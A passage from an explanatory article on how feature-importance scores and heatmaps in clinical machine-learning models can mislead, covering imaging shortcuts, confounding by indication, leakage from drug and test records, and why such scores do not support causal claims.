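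On real patients, MSFI differed significantly between correct and incorrect predictions for 12 of the 16 methods, but the scores overlapped too much for a doctor to use them to spot an individual error. The six neurosurgeons who rated the maps agreed little with each other (0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Jin and colleagues conclude that all 16 methods failed both requirements. They tested only one task and one way of combining sequences, so results may be better for other models, but a developer who relies on a heatmap should have to show that it is accurate for their model.

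One alternative is to build the explanation into the model. *SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) trains a selector for each data type to pick a limited number of elements, such as image patches. The model makes its prediction from those alone, so nothing outside the selection can reach the classifier directly. But the selector takes the whole image as input, so its choice of patches could convey information about the rest. A selected patch could also contain a corner marker, and the explanation would then be faithful even though the model was using a shortcut.

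### Heatmaps as a debugging aid

Heat outside the relevant anatomy is a good reason to investigate a model, but heat inside it provides little reassurance. In the COVID-19 study, heatmaps repeatedly highlighted corner markers, arrows and the edges of the image, where no radiologist would look for the disease. DeGrave and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on such features by swapping markers and moving the shoulders to the top of an image. They might not have known what to edit without the heatmaps, which could not have confirmed the suspicion on their own.

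An unusual balance between data types can also help identify suspicious cases, as it did with the planted hospital marker. It is less reliable for text shortcuts. At a threshold that caught every planted image shortcut, Hasić and colleagues caught only 74% of planted text shortcuts, with no false alarms among the cases tested. They warn that a common shortcut may look normal. If every ward X-ray carries the same scanner signature, a model that relies on it will do so routinely, and no single patient will stand out.

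### When the model follows the text

A vision-language model, which takes an image and text and answers in words, may make the opposite error and ignore the image. In *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025) tested six open models on 10,000 chest X-rays with their radiology reports and 2,000 eye images with clinical notes. They replaced either the image or the text with one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. Replacing the image usually changed little, but replacing the text turned correct answers into wrong ones, in more than 60% of cases for some models, and the models often gave the wrong answers with high confidence. Models with medical training were also susceptible, although one of them, Med-LLaVA, was less so.

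For the chest X-rays, this preference may be partly reasonable. The text was a radiologist's report on the same X-ray. Such reports often contain the answer, and a radiologist is probably more reliable than a small general-purpose model. But the model can't serve as a second reader. If the report is wrong or belongs to another patient, the model will tend to repeat the error, and a doctor may mistake the matching result for independent confirmation.

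*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley et al., 2023) found the same tendency in larger models, including GPT-4, on 1,014 cases. More informative text raised the models' accuracy but did not help human readers interpret the images. Even a mild suggestion of a wrong diagnosis lowered accuracy, including in cases the models had answered correctly from the image alone. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these error rates may no longer apply, but the swap test is easy to repeat on any model a hospital is considering.

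### Checks to ask for

The training data is the first thing to check. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports DeGrave and Janizek's advice that every participating hospital should contribute patients both with and without the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that summarises a dataset and suggests images for manual review.

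Developers can also test for a shortcut before they train the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond only to one property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate patients with the disease from those without it, the dataset contains that shortcut. The study found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely used COVID-19 dataset, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the property tested, so a dataset could pass and still have telltale corner markers.

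After training a model, developers should try to predict age, sex, scanner and ward from the image features it uses. If they can't, the model is unlikely to depend on these variables. If they can, they should test the model on matched patients, as Badgeley and colleagues did, and compare the AUC with that from an unmatched test set of the same size. A large fall suggests that the model depends on the matched variables, but there is another possible explanation. Scanner and ward can correlate with how severe or visible the disease is, so matching may leave patients who are harder to classify even for a model that uses the disease sign.

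Swapping images between patients shows how this affects the imaging weight. In the earlier permutation example, shuffling images among all patients lowered the AUC from 0.85 to 0.73. If shuffling them only among patients of similar age, sex and build who were scanned on the same machine lowered it to 0.82, the loss would be 0.03 instead of 0.12. Up to three quarters of the apparent importance of imaging may then reflect who the patients were and where they were scanned, although some of the difference may also come from the implausible combinations that unrestricted shuffling creates.

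Developers should test the model at an outside hospital and report the AUC for each hospital separately, because a pooled figure can hide a result like the one at Mount Sinai and NIH. A good outside result doesn't rule out shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a model that relies on these may do well there for the wrong reasons. Chest drains are also common everywhere, so the most informative test group for a pneumothorax model is patients who don't have a drain yet.

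## Ask what the drug-record weight stands for

A chest drain on an X-ray shows that a doctor has already treated the patient, and every entry in a drug record is also evidence of care. An entry for a diuretic suggests that the patient took one. It also suggests that the patient had access to a doctor, that the doctor suspected fluid retention and thought it serious enough to treat, and that diuretics are the usual choice at that hospital. A 20% weight for drug records can come from any of this information, little of which may concern the drug's effect on the body.

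*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient to whom a model gave a 93% chance of readmission within 30 days. The six inputs that raised the predicted risk most were all drugs: prednisone, etoposide, mesna, doxorubicin, dexamethasone and ondansetron. Their scores add up to 1.54 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Ondansetron treats the nausea that chemotherapy causes, so it probably didn't create the need for readmission. The researchers infer that the patient was receiving aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that wasn't responding well. They stress that a human expert has to make this inference, because the model is not causal.

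The number of entries is informative too. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those in class 4 of a standard health rating, who have life-threatening disease, had 6.85 times as many days with medication orders as the healthy patients in class 1. A model could therefore estimate severity by counting orders, whatever the drugs were.

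Drug records also overlap with laboratory data. *Feature importance analysis for patient management decisions* (2026) found that medication orders often follow simple patterns in recent measurements and the time since earlier orders. Part of a drug's weight may therefore reflect the blood result that prompted the prescription.

### Why a helpful drug can look dangerous

Confounding by indication is the distortion that arises because sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment. In a hypothetical group of 2,000 patients, half have severe disease and half have mild disease. Doctors give a drug to 80% of the patients with severe disease and 20% of those with mild disease, and it prevents a quarter of deaths in both groups.

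| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Mild | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 255 of 1,000 (25.5%) | 160 of 1,000 (16.0%) |

The drug helps in both severity groups, yet treated patients die more often overall, because 80% of them have severe disease compared with 20% of untreated patients. A model that has only the drug record will predict a 25.5% risk of death with the drug and 16.0% without it. Both predictions are correct for this hospital, but stopping the drug would not save lives.

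Once the model also has a measure of severity, the sign reverses. The drug lowers the predicted risk by 10 percentage points in severe patients and by 2.5 points in mild ones.

Even then, a chart of conditional Shapley values may show the drug as a danger sign. For a severe patient on the drug, the marginal value is −0.035 but the conditional value is +0.014, because taking the drug is evidence of severe disease and conditional values include that evidence in the drug's score.

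In practice, a model rarely has a perfect measure of severity. Suppose its only evidence is an image that correctly identifies some share of severe patients and the same share of mild ones, whether or not they take the drug. The table shows how many percentage points the drug adds to the predicted risk:

| Patients the image classifies correctly | Image looks severe | Image looks mild | Average |
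|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | +9.5 | +9.5 | +9.5 |
| 80% | +3.7 | +7.0 | +5.3 |
| 90% | −1.4 | +3.6 | +1.1 |
| 95% | −5.1 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| 100% | −10.0 | −2.5 | −6.3 |

When the image is right 80% of the time, the drug still looks dangerous in both groups. At 90%, the drug's benefit and the remaining confounding nearly cancel on average, so a drug that prevents a quarter of deaths could seem almost irrelevant. A better scanner or image encoder can therefore change the size and even the sign of the drug's weight, although the drug's effect on patients is the same.

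Reviewers can ask for the drug's signed score with and without the best available measure of severity. A large change suggests that the drug entry was standing in for severity. A small change is weaker evidence that it wasn't, because the doctor may have noticed something that no measurement captured. An importance ranking also can't identify the confounders. *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) explains that a confounder must be relevant to both the choice of treatment and the outcome, whereas SHAP values for an outcome model cover only the prediction of the outcome.

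Published charts often contain drugs that probably act as severity markers. In *Interpretable machine learning-based prediction of mortality in critical cancer patients with delirium*, a coma score ranked first, followed by antibiotics, propofol (a sedative) and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). All three drug features ranked above APACHE II, a standard score for severity of illness. Doctors' prescribing decisions may reflect information about the patient that APACHE II lacks.

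*Unveiling etiology and mortality risks in community-acquired pneumonia* shows how easily a reader can interpret the signs of SHAP values selectively. Antibiotic use had the largest effect in its SHAP chart and lowered the predicted risk of death. The paper suggests that enoxaparin, which also lowered the predicted risk, may reflect effective treatment, and that tocilizumab and prednisolone, which raised it, may be markers of severe disease. Both readings are plausible, but the sign alone isn't enough to tell which is right. A drug can also look protective because doctors withhold it from patients who are already dying. In the same chart, anticoagulant use raised the predicted risk, although enoxaparin is an anticoagulant.

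### How asthma came to look protective

An unrecorded treatment can distort a score as much as unrecorded severity can. In the mid-1990s, a US project built models to predict death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana and colleagues recount that one program learned the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor, but the pattern in the data was real because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

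The doctors on the project gave this explanation, and nobody appears to have tested it separately. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they said the rule was "probably" a true pattern and that patients with asthma probably also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing.

To see how the reversal works, suppose that under ordinary care pneumonia kills 10% of patients without asthma and 20% of patients with it, and that intensive care cuts the risk of death by 60%. If every patient with asthma goes to intensive care, 8% of them die. A model without a record of that care will predict a lower risk for patients with asthma (8%) than for those without it (10%). A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had made the risk low.

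The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The regression had learned the same pattern, but the researchers could see the asthma weight and correct it. A neural network might also have contained similar errors that nobody would find.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained and tested a model on data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model adds up a separate, visible curve for each input and for a few pairs of inputs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspect also led to earlier or more aggressive care.

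A clinician should therefore review the direction of every influential input and, where it is unexpected, ask what treatment those patients received. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting the asthma curve or redrawing it by hand, but a redrawn curve is an expert's opinion, not an estimate from data. Retraining without asthma may not help either, because the model could pick up the same pattern from wheezing, which is also an input.

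### When a test order predicts more than its result

Laboratory orders reflect clinical judgement, much as prescriptions do. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of 272 common tests (86%), having an order for the test was associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

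*Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains that hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning so that results are ready for the ward round, while patients with worrying symptoms may have tests at other hours. A late-evening blood test can therefore signal concern even if its result is normal.

*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) reports a similar pattern in predicting the onset of sepsis within 12 hours in intensive care. The number of hours since admission alone gave an AUC of 0.728. Adding the number of recent measurements, without their values, raised it to 0.761, and then adding the clinical values raised it only to 0.779. The last gain, 0.018, measures only what the values add to the hours and measurement counts, so the values may still be informative on their own.

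Test values matter more in some settings. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues predicted complications over two years. A model given only the number and time span of measurements had an average AUC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. These patients had standard panels of tests at nearly every visit, so a sodium result usually meant that the panel had been ordered, not that a doctor suspected a sodium problem.

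Developers can run the same comparison for drug records by training a baseline model on the number and timing of orders, without the drug names. If it is almost as accurate as the full model, most of the drug-record weight may reflect how busy the clinical team was with the patient. That can be useful for planning staffing, but less useful for an alarm meant to warn doctors about something they haven't noticed.

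### Drugs started after the outcome began

Leakage occurs when a model receives information that would not be available at the time of prediction. A drug record can cause leakage if the drug was given in response to the outcome. For example, if a doctor starts an antibiotic at noon to treat sepsis, the record of it will "predict" sepsis very well in a model meant to predict at 8 a.m. *bioLeak* (2026) lists medications that follow from the diagnosis as a source of leakage in health records.

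Such errors are common. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review of 92 studies that predicted outcomes of a hospital stay from MIMIC, a widely used hospital database. In 37 of them, the inputs included diagnosis codes that the hospital finalised only after discharge.

Checking the time of every input can reveal leakage. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) audits a model that predicts death from the first 48 hours in intensive care. The researchers excluded drug administrations outside that window, and they excluded diagnosis codes because these had no timestamps. They also found that an earlier version had used the total length of stay, which is known only at discharge, and they replaced all of that version's results.

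Correct timestamps don't remove every problem, because a doctor may recognise the illness before the patient meets its formal definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested a widely used commercial model, the Epic sepsis model, on 77,582 hospital stays:

| Predictions included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 |
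| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. The model was no better than chance before doctors had acted.

Part of the fall may be because the model had fewer data at that stage. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a cut-off changes the mix of predictions and how common the outcome is among them. The difference in AUC therefore doesn't directly measure how much the model relied on doctors' judgement.

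The result also doesn't apply to every sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested a later version of the Epic model at four sites. The model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 overall and 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures. Its correct predictions of sepsis came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before those orders, depending on the site.

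Developers should repeat this test with more than one sign that clinicians have recognized the illness. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, stopping at the first order for cultures or intravenous antibiotics did not lower the AUC for the Sepsis-3 definition, but stopping at the first lactate order lowered it to 0.75.

For outcomes that develop over months, developers can instead leave a gap between the last input and the earliest outcome they count. When Lübberstedt and colleagues excluded events in the first 90 days, the AUC for death barely changed (0.697 to 0.696), but the AUC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062. Some of the laboratory tests may have been done to diagnose those infections.

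### What an empty drug record means

Many datasets use 0 both for patients who did not receive the drug and for patients whose medication was not recorded. Van de Beld and colleagues did this for the hip-fracture patients without medication data. The two groups can have very different risks.

Suppose a drug has no effect on survival. Of 2,000 emergency patients, 100 die before anyone enters their medication. Half of the remaining 1,900 take the drug, and 10% of each group die. If the software codes the 100 missing records as "no drug", the untreated group has 195 deaths among 1,050 patients, or 18.6%, and the drug appears to cut the risk of death by almost half.

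The error can also go in the other direction. In Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia data, a blood urea value of 0 meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model predicted a lower risk for these patients, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look well.

Developers should use separate codes for "received", "did not receive" and "no record", and report how many patients fall into each group. They should then recompute the drug-record weight using only patients with complete records. If it drops sharply, the model was probably using the gaps in the records. Patients with complete records may also differ from the rest, so developers should compare the two groups' age, severity and death rate.

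### Prescribed, dispensed or taken

An entry may mean that a doctor prescribed a drug, that a pharmacy dispensed it or that a nurse gave it to the patient. A prescription is good evidence of what the doctor thought, but weaker evidence that the patient took the drug. None of these records would include the paracetamol a patient took at home before coming to the emergency department.

Suppose a drug lowers stroke risk from 20% to 10%, but only 60% of patients prescribed it take it. If the patients who take it are otherwise similar to those who don't, the average risk among everyone prescribed it is 14%. A model trained on prescriptions would estimate a reduction of 6 percentage points instead of 10. The gap could be larger or smaller in practice, because people who take their tablets reliably may also look after their health in other ways.

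Researchers should state which event their drug data record. If a hospital records both prescriptions and administrations, developers can train the model separately on each and compare the scores. Orders that staff cancelled before the first dose are especially informative because the drug had no chance to act. Any link between such an order and the outcome must come from the doctor's judgement, the reason for the cancellation or some other feature of the patient's care.

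### When prescribing changes

A drug's weight can go out of date even if the drug's biological effect stays the same. In the worked example, suppose a new guideline leads doctors to give the drug to half of the severe patients and half of the mild ones. The death rate is now 18.75% with the drug and 25% without it. The old model that omits severity still predicts 25.5% with the drug and 16.0% without it, so it ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and its AUC falls from 0.57 to 0.45. A model that includes severity would remain accurate, because severity is the only reason for the difference in prescribing in this example.

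Practice also varies between hospitals. *Machine learning prediction of sepsis in paralytic ileus using interpretable clinical models* describes its treatment inputs as indicators of severity, not causes, and acknowledges that differences in sedation and infection management could affect them. If one hospital sedates only its sickest patients and another sedates almost everyone on a ventilator, a sedative in the record indicates a different level of risk at each.

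A hospital can plot the share of patients who receive each high-ranking drug, by year and by severity. A sudden change is a reason to retest the model on recent patients and recompute the weight with an accuracy-based score. Lübberstedt and colleagues tested their model on three periods and found average AUCs of 0.72 before 2013, 0.66 from 2013 to 2018 and 0.75 from 2019 onwards. The AUC did not decline steadily as PARP inhibitors, a newer class of cancer drugs, came into use. However, their model uses laboratory values and not drug records, so a model that uses prescriptions could be more sensitive to such a change.

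## Decide whether the score can support a causal claim

A hospital could fix every problem with its drug records and still not know whether giving more or less of a drug would help. The same is true of laboratory values and scans. Anyone who goes from "this input scored highest" to "we should treat it" makes three inferences, usually without stating them:

1. The score is high, so the model depends on the input.
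2. The model depends on the input, so the outcome depends on it.
3. The outcome depends on the input, so changing it would help the patient.

### From the score to the model

Marginal Shapley values are the safest basis for inferring that the model uses an input, because conditional values can credit an input that the model ignores. But readers usually also want to know whether the prediction would rise or fall if the input rose, and the score may not show this.

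Suppose a model predicts risk from lactate alone. It predicts a risk of 0.10 at the baseline lactate of 1 and 0.50 at the patient's lactate of 4. SHAP and integrated gradients both give lactate a score of +0.40, because the scores must add up to the difference between the two predictions. The score is the same whether a further rise in lactate would raise or lower the predicted risk. It would raise the risk if the model's predictions climb steadily from a lactate of 1 to 4 and beyond, and lower it if they peak at 0.60 when lactate is 3 and then decline.

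Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. They imagine a reader who sees only the scores and must decide between two possible behaviours of the model near the patient's value, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling model and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model that is hardest to judge. They proved that

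specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit. The result holds under these conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the scores add up to the difference from the baseline, as in the lactate example. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's score depends only on its own curve. Integrated gradients and the usual marginal form of SHAP meet both conditions.
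- **The input can vary continuously** around the patient's value, and the baseline includes values further away.
- **The type of model is flexible enough** to take many shapes, as neural networks are. Linear models are an exception, and most methods describe them correctly.

The limit concerns the hardest model, so scores might still work for the models that training usually produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, none of them clinical. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at finding the direction that raised the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the input. Simpler methods such as the plain gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better on images. The image tests used scores for single pixels, so they are weaker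 evidence about the score of a whole scan.

The theorem also doesn't cover a yes/no drug entry, because it needs an input with more than a few possible values. For the same reason, it fits one of the paper's own medical examples only loosely. In 2021, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials, each of which either applies or doesn't, had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment changes the rate of death. A value near zero is still weak evidence of no effect, because a criterion can raise the hazard ratio alongside some criteria and lower it alongside others, and these effects can average out to about zero.

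A simple remedy is to rerun the model with lactate values from 3 to 5, keeping everything else fixed, and plot the predictions. A few dozen runs should usually be enough for one laboratory value. For ten inputs that vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs can detect a small sensitivity more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided that the model's output never changes too steeply. The plot shows how the model responds to lactate, but not how changing lactate would affect patients.

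### From the model to the outcome

A model can depend on an input that has nothing to do with the outcome. In Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, the example is a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate eaten + 40 × diabetes + noise

In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and patients with and without it eat the same breakfasts. With a glucose reading of 135, the probability of diabetes is 98% if the patient ate 40 grams of carbohydrate but only 7% after 80 grams, because the larger breakfast explains most of the reading. A good model therefore lowers the predicted risk as carbohydrate increases, and larger amounts get negative Shapley values. Carbohydrate is a suppressor here because the model uses it only to interpret the glucose reading, so its negative values are not evidence that eating more carbohydrate protects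 against diabetes.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a more ordinary example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, the model uses age to correct the reading. They argue that a method can't guide treatment or discovery unless the inputs it marks as important are at least associated with the outcome, and that SHAP, permutation importance and integrated gradients all fail this test.

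An association can also come from the way the data were collected. *Antibiotic-associated adverse events in bone and joint infections* presents a model that predicts which reports of drug reactions involve death or a life-threatening event. Five of its top 20 SHAP features describe the report rather than the patient's biology, including the year and whether a physician submitted it. The paper warns against reading these as causes. A reader probably wouldn't mistake the report year for a cause, but could easily mistake the total number of reactions for one because it sounds like a clinical finding.

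### From the outcome to the treatment

The glucose reading is strongly associated with diabetes, but in the equation diabetes raises glucose, so skipping breakfast would lower the reading without changing the disease. Haufe and colleagues similarly note that treating a symptom may change the model's output without affecting the underlying condition. An association can also come from confounding by indication, as when doctors reserve a drug for the sickest patients.

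An importance score can have the wrong sign even when the feature is a real cause of the outcome. Martin and Haufe simulated patients in whom a high body mass index raises the risk of type 2 diabetes. The model also received a glucose reading and the average blood sugar, both of which depend on body mass index and on diabetes. Among patients with the same glucose reading, a high body mass index accounts for part of the reading, so diabetes becomes a less likely explanation. Body mass index therefore got negative Shapley values overall, although on its own it was associated with a higher risk. Interpreting those values as causal effects would lead a doctor to the false conclusion that gaining weight protects patients from diabetes.

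Even when an input is a cause and the sign is right, the input can change in several ways. A patient may lose weight through diet, surgery or cancer, with very different consequences. The score for body mass index doesn't distinguish between these causes of weight loss, so it can't predict the effect of any one.

### Changing the record and changing the patient

Some papers report "interventional Shapley values", a term with two meanings, as Taufiq and colleagues explain. It sounds like evidence about treatment, but in SHAP software it usually has the meaning used by Janzing and colleagues, where the intervention changes the number entered into the model. This gives the ordinary marginal values. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead imagine changing the patient's actual blood pressure and letting the consequences follow.

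The two can give very different results. Suppose high blood pressure (X) damages an organ, and the damage (M) shows on a scan and determines the outcome. X and M both have an average of zero, and each unit of blood pressure adds one unit of damage on average. Since the scan already shows the damage, the model learns f = M and ignores blood pressure. One patient has x = 1 and m = 1.5, so blood pressure accounts for 1.0 of the damage and other causes account for 0.5.

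If someone types a blood pressure of 0 into the record, the prediction stays at 1.5. If treatment had kept the patient's real blood pressure at 0, the expected damage would have been 0.5, and so would the prediction. The Shapley formula needs the average prediction for each set of fixed inputs:

| What the analyst fixes | Average prediction, changing the record | Average prediction, changing the patient |
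|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Blood pressure at 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damage at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Blood pressure never adds anything when the analyst changes the record. When the analyst changes the patient, blood pressure adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, averaging 0.5. Damage adds 1.5 if first and 0.5 if second, averaging 1.0. These averages are the symmetric causal Shapley values. The asymmetric version uses only the order in which the cause comes first.

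| Score | Blood pressure | Organ damage |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 1.5 |
| Symmetric causal | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Asymmetric, blood pressure first | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Blood pressure scores zero in the top row because the scan already shows the damage it caused. Ablation would give the same false impression, since retraining the model without blood pressure would not reduce its accuracy. Yet keeping the pressure at its average would have prevented two thirds of this patient's expected excess risk. None of the three rows shows whether lowering it now would reverse existing damage, which is a separate medical question.

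### The same mistake in a regression table

Epidemiologists call this error the "Table 2 fallacy", after the table where medical papers often print regression coefficients. According to *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Westreich and Greenland popularised the term in 2013 for the habit of reading every coefficient in one regression model as a comparable effect.

In the blood pressure example, a regression of the outcome on both blood pressure and organ damage gives a coefficient of 0 for blood pressure and 1 for damage. A regression on blood pressure alone gives it a coefficient of 1. Both blood pressure coefficients are correct. The 0 is the effect of blood pressure that doesn't pass through organ damage, and the 1 is its total effect.

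*Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* works through a similar case with education, occupation and income. Education affects occupation, both affect income, and all three affect health. If these assumptions are right and there is no other confounding, a model with all three gives the full effect of income. But the coefficient for occupation leaves out its effect through income, and the coefficient for education leaves out its effects through occupation and income. If better jobs and higher incomes improve health, comparing the three coefficients would make education look less important than it is.

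A SHAP bar chart can contain the same error. In a linear model, marginal scores depend directly on the coefficients, so their meanings differ across inputs just as the coefficients' meanings do. More flexible models have no such coefficients, but they also use each input alongside all the others. *Reflection on modern methods* uses the example of chemotherapy and blood clots to explain that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. Reading a chart with 20 bars as a list of effects could therefore require 20 separate analyses.

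### Adding a causal diagram

If a score lacks causal information, the analyst can try to supply it. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average a feature's contributions only over the orders in which known causes come before their effects, which doesn't require a complete causal diagram. They tested this on a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, placing age, sex, native country and race before all other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. In a clinical model, a genetic variant that acts through many later measurements could rise in the ranking in the same way.

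Frye and colleagues also describe the opposite order, with effects before causes. In the blood pressure example, this returns the scores to 0 and 1.5. So the analyst can give blood pressure two thirds of the credit or none, depending on whether the chart is meant to emphasise root causes or immediate ones.

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the average predictions instead, as in the "changing the patient" column. Their method needs a partial causal order. For inputs that the analyst can't put in order, the analyst also has to specify whether they are correlated because of an unmeasured common cause or because they affect each other. *shapr* (2025), a software package that computes both kinds of score, takes this information as input from the user.

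They also found a weakness in the asymmetric values. Suppose a model predicts 1 if exactly one of two unrelated signs is present. When the prediction is 1, each sign has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst draws an arrow in the diagram to place one sign before the other, even though the first has no effect on the second, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second. The first sign then disappears from the chart, even though the model still uses it.

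The causal part of this score comes entirely from the assumed diagram. Suppose instead that blood pressure is harmless, and a genetic condition both raises it and damages the organ. The correlation between pressure and damage could be the same, and so could the model. But lowering blood pressure would no longer prevent damage, so the symmetric causal value of blood pressure would be 0 instead of 0.5. We can't tell from the data on pressure and damage which diagram is correct, and the Shapley calculation doesn't test either of them.

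Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the diagram only replaces stated assumptions with hidden ones. This is a good reason to draw the diagram, because a cardiologist can then dispute an arrow, but the scores still aren't evidence that the arrow is right. Researchers can test a diagram if it implies that certain variables are unrelated, but several diagrams often pass the same tests.

Even with the right diagram, these values explain the model's prediction rather than the true outcome. The formula for the version by Heskes and colleagues averages the model's output, although Taufiq and colleagues describe that version as estimating contributions to the true outcome. If high blood pressure also caused strokes by a route that the model had missed, the score would not include that effect.

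Martin and Haufe's method, cc-Shapley, uses the outcome itself. It gives breakfast a score of zero and restores the expected sign for body mass index. But it needs a known causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and two fitted models for every input in every combination. It doesn't suit raw images because a given pixel shows different anatomy in different patients, so the pixel can't have a fixed place in a diagram. A multimodal study would first have to turn the scan into a defined measurement, such as the degree of organ damage.

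### Evidence that supports a causal claim

A randomised trial gives the most direct evidence for a causal claim. To test whether treating blood pressure helps, researchers assign patients at random to treatment or no treatment and compare their outcomes. Any other differences between the groups, including those nobody measured, are due to chance. The result applies to the treatment tested, in patients like those who took part, and doesn't depend on where blood pressure ranked in any model. Temperature ranked first in the blood-culture model, but a randomised trial of paracetamol for fever found no improvement in survival.

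When a trial isn't possible, researchers can design an observational study around one stated treatment. *Decoding the genomic symphony* contrasts this approach with SHAP and lists its main steps, including defining the causal quantity of interest, examining the assumptions and checking whether the result is robust. Most of the effort goes into choosing which variables to adjust for. In a study of blood pressure treatment, researchers may need to adjust for organ damage seen on a scan before treatment, because it could have influenced the doctor's decision to prescribe. They should not adjust for damage seen on a scan a year later, because the treatment may work by preventing that damage. A prediction model will use whichever scan predicts best, regardless of when it was taken.

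The hypothetical drug prevented a quarter of deaths, but treated patients died more often overall because doctors gave it mainly to severe cases. A study designed to estimate the drug's effect would compare treated and untreated patients of equal severity, then average the differences over the severe and mild halves of the group. It would find that the drug reduces the risk of death by 6.25 percentage points. Adjusting for severity is enough here because it is the only confounder in the example. In a real study, researchers should also calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain the result.

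Researchers should then interpret only the estimate for the treatment. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, considers the other coefficients "not worth reporting". How strong a conclusion researchers can draw depends on how well the study met the assumptions. If it met them only weakly, *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* advises treating the result as an association, although it can still contribute to a conclusion drawn from several imperfect studies.

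### Scores as a source of hypotheses

A common defence of importance scores is that they show researchers where to look. The gene experiment by Chen and colleagues supports this, because ranking genes by either marginal or conditional values identified the 40 relevant ones faster than a random ranking would. But the conditions were favourable, because the simulation excluded two effects that can occur in hospital records. The drug response couldn't affect the genes, and no doctor's decision could affect either.

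*Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* also defends exploratory use, arguing that methods should be judged by whether they give insight into the structure of a clinical problem. Haufe and colleagues are more sceptical, because a list that includes suppressors can lead researchers to study variables that have no connection with the disease. They accept that methods designed to exclude suppressors can provide sensible starting points.

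How much this matters depends on the consequences of a false lead. A laboratory can test 50 genes fairly cheaply, whereas a clinical trial takes years and exposes patients to risk. Before proposing a trial, researchers should at least check whether the input is associated with the outcome on its own, and whether it preceded the outcome. Checking each input's own association would have eliminated breakfast and given body mass index the right sign. This check would miss an input that matters only in combination with another, so a negative result is not conclusive.

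### How medical papers word such claims

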